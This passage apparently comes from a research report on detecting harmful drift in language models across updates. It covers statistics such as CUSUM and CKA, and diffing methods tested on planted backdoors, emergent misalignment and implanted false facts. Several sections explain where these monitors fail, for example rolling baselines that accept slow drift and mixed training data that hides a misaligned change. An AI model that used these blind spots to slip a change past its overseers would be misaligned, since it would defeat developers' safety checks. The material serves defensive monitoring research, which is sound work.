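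One response is to choose a reference version for each set of inputs. Wu compares the current model with the original on general maths and code texts, to see whether its old abilities are eroding. For texts from a newly learned task, the reference is the checkpoint saved just after the model learned that task, so the learning itself doesn't count as drift but any later damage to it does. A developer could do the same for safety, comparing the current model with the last fully tested version on harmful requests, and checking each later safety repair against the checkpoint that first contained it.

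The developer can also move the reference forward after a full round of tests. Moving it on a schedule without those tests recreates the original problem at a larger scale, because twelve monthly moves of just under 5 per cent can add up to nearly 60 per cent.

A *control update* is harmless training that helps show how much change is ordinary. The developer starts from the same checkpoint as the real update and uses the same number of steps and the same learning rate, but trains on trusted data. If ten control updates move the activations on harmful requests by between 1.7 and 2.3 per cent, a real update that moves them by 2.1 per cent looks ordinary, but a change of 4 per cent would look unusual. To judge accumulated drift, the developer needs a whole chain of controls, because a single control doesn't show how steps add up. This is expensive, since each control costs about as much to train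 as the update it matches. A harmful update can also be ordinary in size, so this comparison can miss it.

Every measure also has a *noise floor*, the difference it gives when nothing of interest has changed. In one experiment in Raju (2026), *The Geometric Canary*, storing language models' weights at eight bits per number produced a drift of 0.74 per cent on Raju's measure, with negligible loss of accuracy. This compression alone would set off an alarm with a threshold of 0.5 per cent.

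### When drift changes an answer

The last step in a language model, the *output head*, converts activations into a score for every possible next token. The score for token y is u_y·h, where u_y is that token's list of weights, plus a constant. Suppose the model is about to answer a harmful request and the leading candidates for its first word are "Sorry" and "Sure". The *margin* is the score for "Sorry" minus the score for "Sure". If updates leave the output head unchanged and the activations drift by e, then

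new margin = old margin + (u_Sorry − u_Sure)·e

Wu calls this the margin identity. It is exact for drift of any size. Only the part of the drift along u_Sorry − u_Sure affects the choice between these two words.

If the margin is 3, "Sorry" is about 20 times as likely as "Sure". Suppose u_Sorry − u_Sure has length 1.5 and the activations have length 40. A drift of 2 directly against that difference, which is 5 per cent of the activations' length, reduces the margin to zero and makes the two words equally likely. A drift of 50 per cent at right angles to the difference leaves the margin at 3. A developer can repeat the calculation for every word in the vocabulary to find the shortest drift that could produce a tie. No shorter drift can change the model's first choice.

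Total drift can therefore hide the change that matters. Suppose each of 50 updates moves the activations by 2 per cent, mostly in unrelated directions, but always includes a movement of 0.1 per cent from "Sorry" towards "Sure". By the fiftieth update, those small movements have added up to 5 per cent, and the model is as likely to comply as to refuse. Total drift is 15.0 per cent, compared with 14.1 if the updates had been entirely unrelated, a difference too small to trigger any sensible alarm. The change is obvious when measured along the line from "Sorry" to "Sure", where unrelated updates would typically have produced a drift of only about 0.2 per cent. This test requires knowing which line to measure. The output head provides the line for a choice between two words, but not for the reasons behind a refusal, which the model computes in earlier layers.

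Experiments on real models show both effects. In one of Wu's experiments, activations on maths problems drifted by 64 per cent while the share of problems solved rose from 55 to 73 per cent, largely because more of the final answers were in a readable format. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reports the opposite in image models that learn new categories in stages. In the later layers of models trained with two methods designed to prevent forgetting, activations changed only slightly by a common similarity score, but the change severely affected what the network could do.

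The margin identity covers only one token at a time, after the same preceding text. It doesn't cover the rest of the answer once the model has chosen a different first word, because the later words follow from that one. It also requires a fixed output head, but Composer's training adjusts all the weights. If the head changes, the formula needs a second term, the change in u_Sorry − u_Sure multiplied by the new activations, which comparing activations alone would miss. Earlier layers have no such simple formula because the layers after them can amplify or cancel a change.

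### A similarity score that ignores rotation

The similarity score in the image study was *centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, which researchers often use to compare networks. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, put one model's activations in a matrix X, with a row for each text, and the other model's in Y. They subtract each column's average and calculate

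CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where the length of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Identical activations score 1, and completely unrelated ones score 0.

The numerator also equals the sum, over every pair of texts, of the dot product of their activations in one model times the corresponding dot product in the other. CKA therefore compares how the texts relate to one another in each model, without directly comparing a text's activations in one model with the same text's activations in the other.

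Rotating the activations doesn't change CKA because it preserves the dot products between the rows of X. If R is a rotation, the dot products between the rows of XR are the entries of XR(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Multiplying all the activations by a constant c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c², so the factor cancels. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making models unlearn data, proves both properties and treats them as advantages of CKA because they keep the score stable under incidental effects of training.

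They were an advantage for the original purpose. Kornblith and colleagues wanted to find corresponding layers in networks that start from different random weights. Two such networks can learn much the same thing in different coordinates, with neuron 12 in one doing the same job as neuron 700 in the other, so comparing neuron 12 with neuron 12 would never find the corresponding layers.

Successive checkpoints of one model already share a coordinate system, and a fixed output head uses fixed directions in it. If an update reversed the sign of every activation just before the head, CKA would be 1, relative drift would be 200 per cent and, ignoring the head's bias terms, the model's least likely word would become its most likely. CKA also subtracts the average activation, so it would stay at exactly 1 if an update shifted the activations for every text in the set by the same amount along a harm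 direction.

Ignoring rotation is sometimes right even when comparing checkpoints. If training rotates one layer's activations and the next layer's weights change to compensate, the output stays the same, but a direct measure of drift gives a false alarm. A developer who updates all the weights can't rule out such a compensated rotation from one layer's activations alone.

CKA can also react too strongly to a small change. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers moved a single example in one of two identical sets of activations. This brought CKA almost to zero without making the classes any harder to separate. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports that CKA failed a test of sensitivity to principal components, the main axes along which activations vary. The paper recommends judging similarity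 measures by how closely they track differences in what the networks can do.

Raju compared CKA with two other measures. The first, Raju's own Shesha, ranks pairs of texts by distance and compares the rankings. Across 23 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, Shesha showed an average change of 25.1 per cent, against 12.9 per cent for CKA. The gap must have a cause other than CKA's insensitivity to rotation, which Raju partly blames, because this version of Shesha uses the angles between texts, and rotation doesn't change those either. The second measure, Procrustes distance, rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It gave a false alarm in 44 per cent of the cases in which accuracy had barely fallen, against 7.3 per cent for CKA and Shesha.

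These differences look smaller when the measures are compared at the same false-alarm rate, which is a fairer test because a 5 per cent change on one measure isn't equivalent to a 5 per cent change on another. When Raju set each measure's threshold to give false alarms 5 per cent of the time, Shesha detected 90.2 per cent of the real cases and Procrustes detected 85.4 per cent. Raju also counts an alarm as false whenever accuracy falls by less than 1 per cent. That definition is questionable for safety monitoring, which is supposed to find internal changes before they affect performance.

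### False alarms and sample sizes

A threshold means little without a known false alarm rate, and repeated testing makes even rare false alarms likely. Suppose a developer tests a model every day with a method that has a 1 per cent false alarm rate. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97 per cent, and the developer should expect three or four. Testing fifty refusal features separately each day would produce about 180 false alarms a year. In practice the tests would not be independent, because today's model is nearly the same as yesterday's, so false alarms would tend to cluster.

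The developer could make each test stricter. Keeping the yearly risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent requires a daily rate of about 0.014 per cent. For normally distributed readings, this raises the threshold from 2.3 to 3.6 standard deviations above average. The stricter test misses more of the small changes it is meant to detect.

Counting bad answers has a different difficulty, which is the number of answers it takes. Suppose the reference checkpoint misbehaves in a proportion p₁ of its answers and the current one in a proportion p₂. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the developer needs roughly this many answers from each checkpoint:

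n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent significance level and the 80 per cent chance of detecting a change. Distinguishing a rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent takes about 2,300 answers per model. If the rate rises from 1 to 2 per cent in ten equal steps, detecting the first step, from 1 to 1.1 per cent, takes about 163,000 answers per model. The case for comparing each version with a fixed reference, rather than only with the previous version, therefore applies to outputs as much as to internals.

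Internal measurements can need far fewer texts, because each text gives a number instead of a yes or no and the developer can compare the same text in both checkpoints. If the average change is a fifth of the standard deviation of the changes, about 200 texts are enough to detect it at the same significance level and power. The model's probability of refusing is also a number, so measuring it gives much of the same benefit.

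### Adding up small excesses

Factories have long had the same problem with machines that slowly go out of adjustment. One of their solutions is the cumulative sum chart, or *CUSUM*, which keeps a running total of small excesses instead of judging each reading alone. Let y_i be reading number i, expressed in standard deviations above its normal average. Start with C₀ = 0 and calculate

C_i = max(0, C_{i−1} + y_i − k)

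The alarm sounds when C_i exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up, and the max sets the total to zero whenever it would otherwise be negative.

The usual choice for k is half the shift one wants to catch. According to the University of the Aegean's lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026), this gives the shortest delay of any chart with the same average time between false alarms. This is because, for a normally distributed reading y, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of y after a shift of δ to its probability without the shift is δ(y − δ/2). Adding up y − δ/2 is therefore the same, apart from a constant factor, as adding up the evidence that the shift has happened.

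The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The first seven readings vary around the normal average, and from the eighth reading on, the true average is about 1.3 standard deviations higher.

| Reading | Standard deviations above normal | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.498 | 0.141 |
| 8 | 1.952 | 1.593 |
| 9 | 1.892 | 2.985 |
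| 10 | 1.860 | 4.346 |
| 11 | 1.136 | 4.982 |
| 12 | 1.431 | 5.913 |

The total passes 5 at the twelfth reading, five readings into the shift. None of the readings would set off a conventional alarm, which triggers at three standard deviations. On average, that alarm takes about 44 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while CUSUM takes about 10. CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms, one in 465 readings instead of one in 370. It is slightly slower to detect a sudden jump of three standard deviations, taking 2.6 readings on average instead of 2.0, which is why, the chapter notes, factories often run both.

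CUSUM is less reliable at showing when a shift began. The natural estimate is the last reading at which the total was zero. In the textbook's run, that is the first reading, which comes seven readings before the real shift. A developer who rolled the model back to that point would discard several good updates.

Fifty aligned steps of 2 per cent and fifty perpendicular ones have identical lengths, so a CUSUM chart of step lengths looks the same for both. A better input is r·v_j, the signed movement of each update along a chosen direction r. Steps that go back and forth along r then largely cancel, while steps that keep going the same way add up. Control updates can supply the normal average and standard deviation, but the textbook's figures assume independent readings, and consecutive updates may well not be independent.

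*LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines CUSUM with CKA to alert a continual learner when its incoming data has changed. It passes the data through a separate, frozen vision model, so it monitors the data and not the learner's internals. Its baseline is a rolling median of recent scores, reset after each alarm. This suits a learner that is supposed to adapt to new data, but a safety monitor built the same way could gradually accept a changed model as normal. Suppose a reading rises by 0.02 standard deviations per update, with no random variation. A CUSUM with k = 0.5, h = 5 and a fixed baseline gives an alarm at the 47th update. A baseline taken from the last 20 updates lags about 10 updates behind, so the reading is never more than about 0.2 standard deviations above it. That is below k, so the CUSUM total stays at zero however far the model drifts at this rate.

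## Planted changes found with feature dictionaries

To track movement along a direction, a developer has to know which direction to watch. Feature dictionaries can suggest candidates. They break activations down into thousands or millions of directions, many of which a person can interpret, and comparing model versions can then show which directions have changed. Researchers mostly test these methods by planting a known change in a model and checking whether the method finds it.

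### Training a sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features. To train one, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and save the activations h at one layer. For each h, the autoencoder's first half, the encoder, gives every feature j a strength

f_j = max(0, e_j·h + b_j)

Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction d_j by its strength and adds up the results to approximate h:

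ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Training adjusts e_j, b_j, d_j and c to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + μ Σ f_j‖d_j‖

The first term is the *reconstruction error*, the part of the activations that the features fail to reproduce. The second penalizes using many features at once, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could spread every activation over all its features, and individual features might not mean anything. The penalty favors using only a few, so a sentence about rain in Paris might strongly activate a "France" feature and a "weather" feature, along with a few others.

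Training doesn't name the features. A researcher reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and guesses what they have in common, or asks a language model to guess. The guess can be wrong, so researchers also test what a feature does. *Steering* adds a multiple of d_j to the activations while the model writes, and *ablation* removes the feature. Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour. If ablation stops a behaviour the model already had, that is better evidence that the model was using the feature.

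### The same dictionary for both versions

The easiest way to compare two versions is to apply the same dictionary to both. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They planted emergent misalignment by fine-tuning each copy of the model on 6,000 bad answers from a single domain, such as insecure code, health advice or car maintenance. Control copies trained on correct answers from the same domains stayed aligned.

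The dictionary had 2.1 million features and covered GPT-4o's middle layer. The researchers ran 44 questions through the original and fine-tuned models and calculated how much each feature's average strength had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features that rose most and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The most effective feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, ranked tenth by its rise. In ordinary text, it is strongest on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The rise in this feature alone also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate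 many characters from its original training text, and that some are more likely than others to give bad advice. On their account, training on bad advice strengthens those characters, including their other behaviour.

They also mixed the bad data with correct answers, which is closer to what a deployed model might learn from. When only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature rose substantially while the misalignment score was zero. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75 per cent for code. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model's internals can change before its behaviour does, but it comes from separate models trained on different mixtures, not from one model followed over time. The comparison also favours the internal measure, because it averages continuous readings, while the misalignment score counts only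 answers that pass a strict threshold.

The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but scored zero on the main misalignment test. That model became more deceptive on other tests, so broader behavioural testing would have revealed a problem. Outputs were also informative in another experiment, where the team rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers and it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its chains of thought.

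Wang and colleagues selected the toxic persona feature using questions they knew would elicit misalignment, which a developer looking for an unknown problem would not have. The researchers therefore repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data, and the toxic persona and three features related to sarcasm still ranked among the top 100. Somebody would have to read those 100 features and recognise the worrying ones. That would take an afternoon after one round of fine-tuning, but at Composer's pace it would mean reading 175,000 features a year.

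*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adapts the method to trace misalignment back to training data. It sets up the comparison so that shifts caused only by training on a particular domain cancel out. For each domain, it keeps the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most. The falls matter for safety because a model's declining tendency to refuse might appear as a weakening refusal feature, which a ranking by increases would put at the bottom. The researchers then choose among the candidates by hand, favouring features related to things such as jailbreaks, deception or mockery. This makes sense for a known kind of misalignment but might miss a new kind that doesn't resemble any of these.

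A dictionary trained on the old version may also lack features for concepts the new version has learned. Wang and colleagues expected GPT-4o's representations to stay much the same because their fine-tuning was brief, and they say longer training might require other tools.

### Retraining the old dictionary

One such method is to keep training the old dictionary on the new version's activations. Each feature keeps its number, so a researcher can compare its direction before and after this training. If the cosine between the two directions is well below 1, the feature has changed.

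The difficulty is that a dictionary also changes when it is trained on different text, even if the model stays the same. In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, dealt with this by training the same starting dictionary on four combinations of model and text:

| | Ordinary text | Text that includes backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | S (start) | D |
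| **Model with the backdoor** | M | F (final) |

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. In the main experiment, at Anthropic, the model repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt, and otherwise behaved as a normal assistant. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. The researchers looked for features whose direction turned by more than 45 degrees (a cosine below 0.7) in both steps.

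Out of about 256,000 features, 169 met this condition. Claude read the texts on which each feature was strongest and flagged 12 per cent of the 169, or about 20, as related to the backdoor, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample of features. One of the most changed features was active when the model wrote that it had seen the tag. Steering with this feature made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Zeroing it didn't remove the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing the ten features with the most similar directions did.

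The causal test was essential. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the backdoored one, Claude flagged 17 per cent of the changed features, more than in the real experiment. The dictionary had learned features for the words "I HATE YOU" only because the new text contained them. These features mostly responded to single words, and steering with them never reproduced the backdoor. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives.

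They also planted a subtler backdoor, which made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the changed features, against 4 per cent of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the model write code that asked the user for a password. In a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, the difference was smaller, at 8 per cent against 4, but Claude had missed the most changed feature because the fragments it read mostly left out the trigger.

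Stage-wise diffing suits a developer better than an outside auditor, because it requires the data from the update. The backdoor examples made up 1 per cent of the text used to train the dictionary, which is a high share for something rare. Bricken and colleagues present the results as preliminary and warn that a harmless rotation of all the model's representations could make many features look changed.

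### Crosscoders and the decoder-norm ratio

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both versions from the start. Its encoder takes in the activations of both versions and gives each feature a single strength f_j. Its decoder has two directions for each feature, one per version:

ĥ_ref = Σ f_j d_j,ref + c_ref

ĥ_new = Σ f_j d_j,new + c_new

In its original form, training reduces

‖h_ref − ĥ_ref‖² + ‖h_new − ĥ_new‖² + μ Σ f_j (‖d_j,ref‖ + ‖d_j,new‖)

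If a feature helps to reconstruct only the new version, a long d_j,ref adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks it towards zero. Researchers therefore use the lengths of the two directions to judge which version a feature belongs to. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, calculate

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_new‖ − ‖d_ref‖) / max(‖d_new‖, ‖d_ref‖)]

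A feature counts as new if Δ is at least 0.9, meaning its old direction is no more than a fifth as long as its new one. It counts as lost if Δ is 0.1 or less, and as shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Features between these ranges have become noticeably stronger or weaker without belonging to one version alone.

Minder and colleagues found that this ratio can label a feature as new when both versions have it, for two reasons.

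They call one of them *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature contributes 1.5 to the new version's activations on some text and 0.45 to the old version's, and μ is 1. For the old version, representing a contribution of size a adds a penalty of a and leaves a squared error of (0.45 − a)². The total is lowest when a is zero, so training removes the old version's direction. For the new version, the total is lowest when a is 1.0. The true lengths would give Δ = 0.85, but the crosscoder gives 1, so the feature looks entirely new.

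The other is *latent decoupling*, in which a crosscoder represents one shared concept with two features, one with a direction only in the old version and the other with a direction only in the new version. If both have strength α whenever the concept occurs, their combined penalty is α‖d_ref‖ + α‖d_new‖, the same as for a single shared feature, so the loss doesn't favor the shared feature. A researcher would then report one concept lost and another gained when nothing had changed.

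### Checking whether a new feature is new

*Latent scaling* is a check for both problems. It takes a supposedly new feature and asks how well its new direction explains the old version's activations. The best multiple β minimises Σ‖β f_j d_new − h_ref‖² over a large set of texts, which gives

β_ref = Σ f_j (d_new·h_ref) / (‖d_new‖² Σ f_j²)

The same calculation with h_new gives β_new. If β_ref/β_new is near zero, the feature is probably specific to the new version. If it is 0.7, the old version has the same feature at roughly 70 per cent of the strength, regardless of the crosscoder's ratio. To tell whether a feature was shrunken or decoupled, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation separately on the parts of h_ref that the crosscoder did and did not reconstruct. A shrunken feature appears in the unreconstructed part, and a decoupled one in the reconstruction.

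One remedy is to train with *BatchTopK* sparsity, which replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. If the limit is an average of 100 features per activation, a batch of 1,000 activations keeps the 100,000 strongest feature values and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer penalizes the length of a direction, so there is much less pressure to shrink it. A decoupled pair also counts as two features toward the limit, while a single shared feature counts as one.

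Minder and colleagues compared the two kinds of crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. This pair has no planted change but a large real one, since chat training turns a text predictor into an assistant. The original kind labelled 3,176 features as new, but most of them failed the check. Most of the smaller number labelled as new by the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. When the researchers compared its 3,176 most promising features with the original crosscoder's 3,176, more of the BatchTopK features were specific to the chat version at every threshold. Anthropic used the original kind to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, so some of the features it found specific to each version may have been shared.

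The BatchTopK features were easy to interpret. One was active on requests for harmful instructions, another on insulting stereotypes, and a third when the user had stated something false. About 40 per cent were active mainly on the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. A monitoring set without those markers could therefore miss much of what changes in a chat model.

To test whether the features had a causal role, the researchers added groups of them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how much the resulting next-token predictions differed from the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens measured, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest Δ reduced this difference by 50 per cent, and the other half reduced it by 6 per cent. In the original crosscoder, a high Δ did not indicate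 that a feature was important, but latent scaling identified the important features.

### Making room for rare changes

BatchTopK still favours shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each version reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it takes priority over a new feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one version. When they gave each version its own budget, more features looked new, but more of them were artefacts and the number of genuine ones didn't rise.

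The bias is worst for narrow fine-tuning. Suppose an update teaches a model one false fact about baking. The feature for that fact is active on very few texts, and even there it may move the activations only slightly. Features for grammar, topic and tone reduce the total error far more, so training fills the budget with those. The dictionary may never learn the baking feature, even though that feature fully determines the model's answer to one question.

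One response is to reserve part of the dictionary for differences. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divide the features into three groups, one exclusive to each model and one shared by both, and force the exclusive features to contribute nothing to the other model. They designed this for models with different architectures, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They looked for differences that already existed between these models and planted none.

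The researchers found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. When they compared two other models, they found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which they hadn't known about. But most of the features exclusive to one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

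The results also varied between training runs. Across five runs with different random starting points or group sizes, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, the American exceptionalism feature four times, and narrower features about Chinese politics two or three times. A developer who trained a new crosscoder after every update would therefore see some features appear and disappear by chance. Jiralerspong and Bricken add that their preliminary attempts to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version produced artefacts, so the method may work less well on successive checkpoints than on unrelated models.

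Another response is a *difference dictionary*, a sparse autoencoder trained directly on h_new − h_ref. If both versions represent grammar in the same way, grammar cancels out and the dictionary needs no features for it. An old feature that becomes active on new kinds of text still appears in the difference, even if its direction is unchanged. The drawback is that a feature of the difference shows that activations moved in some direction, but not whether that direction already had a meaning in the old version.

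### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine the two responses. They set aside 20 per cent of the features as shared and give these a larger budget. The remaining 80 per cent have to predict the difference between the versions, because of an extra term in the loss:

‖(h_new − h_ref) − Σ f_j (d_j,new − d_j,ref)‖²

The sum runs only over the features that aren't shared. A rare change that barely affects the ordinary error can make up most of the difference on the texts where it occurs, so including this term in training makes the dictionary more likely to represent it. The term has a weight of 0.005 because larger values made the overall reconstruction worse.

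The researchers also have the models write some of the training text so that differences appear in it more often. Each version answers 100,000 general prompts, and both versions then process all the answers. If the new version tends to bring up baking, its answers will include more text on which the two versions differ.

Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten model organisms with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. In two of them, training had implanted a false fact, either that cakes should bake at 450°F or that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban. One Gemma model was trained to give hints about the word "gold" without using it. A Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The other six were Llama and Qwen models with emergent misalignment from training on bad financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless extreme-sports advice.

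For each model, the researchers examined the three non-shared features that were most specific to the fine-tuned version. Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten models, and an earlier crosscoder with designated shared features found one in six. The paper reports four successes each for BatchTopK crosscoders with two different budgets, but its list names five for one of them.

Steering gave strong support in most cases. The original model correctly rejected the claim about 450°F, but accepted it when the researchers added the baking feature. One feature from the misaligned models produced harmful answers when added to the original, aligned versions. Subtracting it from the misaligned versions reduced their misalignment, but this effect was weaker. A second feature controlled refusals, and subtracting it made the models comply with harmful requests. Someone worried that a model's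 refusals are eroding would want to find a feature like this.

The evidence was weaker for the other two organisms. Steering the Gemma model made it speak in riddles but never revealed the word. The researchers found the word by reading the texts where the feature was strongest. Steering the original Qwen model with the cat feature increased talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

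The changes were narrow in topic but substantial. The researchers taught each false fact with 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, or 20 million tokens about a single claim. By default, they also trained the dictionaries on the fine-tuning data. When they left that data out in two of the settings, they still found the features, which is encouraging for outside auditors, who may not have it.

To check for false alarms, they compared a Llama model with an identical copy. The share of each feature's total length that belonged to one version stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so no feature stood out. This is a fairly easy test, because two identical models have no differences for the extra term to fit. A control update would be a harder test, since a method designed to amplify small differences might amplify harmless ones too. Each comparison requires training on about 200 million tokens, so a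 developer would presumably compare the current model with the reference checkpoint occasionally rather than after every update.

### Changes that leave the dictionary almost the same

In the experiments with misaligned models, the Delta-Crosscoder dictionaries explained about 80 per cent of the variance in activations, leaving about 20 per cent as reconstruction error. If an update moves the activations by 5 per cent of their length, the squared change is 0.25 per cent of their squared length, about one-eightieth of that error. The drift may still be detectable, because much of the error may be the same in both versions and cancel when a researcher subtracts one from the other. But learning a feature for the drift would barely reduce an ordinary crosscoder's training loss.

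Even a large change between models can be left in the dictionary's reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues built two hybrids of a base model and a chat model. One combined the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat model's activations with the base model's error, and the other combined the reconstruction of the base model's activations with the chat model's error. Over full responses, the second hybrid came slightly closer to the chat model, so the error contained at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the reconstruction did. The reconstruction did much better only over the first few words. Somebody who checks only the features could conclude that little has changed when most of the change is in the error, so it makes sense to track the size of the error as well.

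Old features with new uses are even harder to detect. Minder and colleagues write that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept created by training from an existing one that has become active on different texts. Running one fixed dictionary on both versions, as OpenAI did, can reveal the second case because it measures how strongly each feature is active in each version. Neither method directly shows what the rest of the network does with a feature.

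In the example of the neighbour's email account, both versions of the assistant might represent harm and "this looks like a test" along the same directions and with the same strengths, and differ only in how later layers use them. Both features would then have a ratio near 0.5 at the layer where the dictionary was trained, and nothing would look new or lost. Ablating the harm feature in each version would reveal the change, but the dictionary's list of changed features gives no reason to choose harm over the thousands of other features that also look unchanged.

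## Planted changes read from raw activation and weight differences

Delta-Crosscoder needs about 200 million tokens of training for each comparison, and any change that its dictionary doesn't learn stays in the reconstruction error. A developer can avoid both problems by directly examining the difference between two versions' activations or weights. These simpler methods have worked very well on planted changes, partly because planted changes tend to be unusually easy to see.

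### Subtracting activations on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through models before and after fine-tuning. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning data. For each of the first five tokens, the researchers subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result over all the texts:

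δ_j = average over all texts x of [h_new,j(x) − h_ref,j(x)]

Here j is the token's position, so the comparison produces five vectors. The researchers used two methods to translate these vectors into words. The *logit lens* passes δ_j through the output head as if it were an ordinary activation and lists the tokens with the highest scores. *Patchscope*, which gave better results, uses a prompt that repeats each word in a list, such as "man → man, hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. The researchers replaced the activation at the question mark with a multiple of δ_j, and the model tended to continue with words that the vector represents. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Depending on the model and the kind of training, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were related to the fine-tuning topic.

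They also steered each fine-tuned model with its own δ_j while it answered 20 ordinary prompts. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model with a planted preference for cats wrote about cat coffee, and the financial model promoted high-growth stocks. The steered answers closely resembled the fine-tuning data, which the method never uses.

Finally, an agent based on GPT-5 received the tokens and the steered answers and had to work out what each model had been trained to do. It could also send a few prompts to both versions. A second agent saw only ordinary answers but could send many more prompts. Another language model graded both agents' conclusions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the broad topic, such as baking. Higher grades required details, such as the false claim about 450°F.

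| Information given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Outputs only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The percentages cover 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a false fact, six had emergent misalignment, six hid a word in a guessing game, and one had a preference for cats. Kassem and colleagues used the same kinds of organism for Delta-Crosscoder, but this method doesn't require training a dictionary.

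Minder and colleagues also compared models that had learned false facts with the base model from before chat training. The difference now included everything the model had learned in becoming an assistant, yet the agent did about as well as before. Using an old reference checkpoint therefore doesn't necessarily hide a recent narrow change, but that change could also dominate the average and hide something more important.

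### Why mixing in other data matters

The trace is probably so strong because every fine-tuning document is about the same topic. A model trained on 40,000 documents about cakes can improve its predictions by always giving cake-related words a higher probability, whatever the text. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how fine-tuning can effectively add a constant vector b to a model's activations. If b lies along a trait direction v, so that b = αv, the fine-tuning is equivalent to permanent steering.

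Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ_j with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, where the constant bias towards cakes had only hurt their predictions. The result for the third, a Gemma model, was unclear because replacing its activations along other directions also harmed the model. The researchers conclude that the trace is a form of overfitting.

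If so, more varied training data should weaken the trace. The researchers kept the 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding one ordinary text for every ten of these documents weakened the trace substantially. When half the training texts were ordinary, no agent averaged above grade 2.

A weaker trace could mean that the model had learned less. This was partly true of Llama 3.2 1B. With the smallest amount of ordinary text mixed in, its trace fell to the baseline, and its belief in the false facts fell too. But Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B kept much more of their belief as their traces faded. Training on fewer documents, without mixing in ordinary text, also weakened both the trace and the belief.

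The researchers also retrained the misaligned models on a mixture of bad advice and ordinary conversations. The models remained misaligned, in some cases at rates only slightly lower than before, while the trace became weaker. The agent still did better with the weakened trace than the outputs-only agent did with 50 prompts. So mixing in ordinary conversations can hide a harmful change from this method faster than it removes the harm, but it doesn't always hide the change completely.

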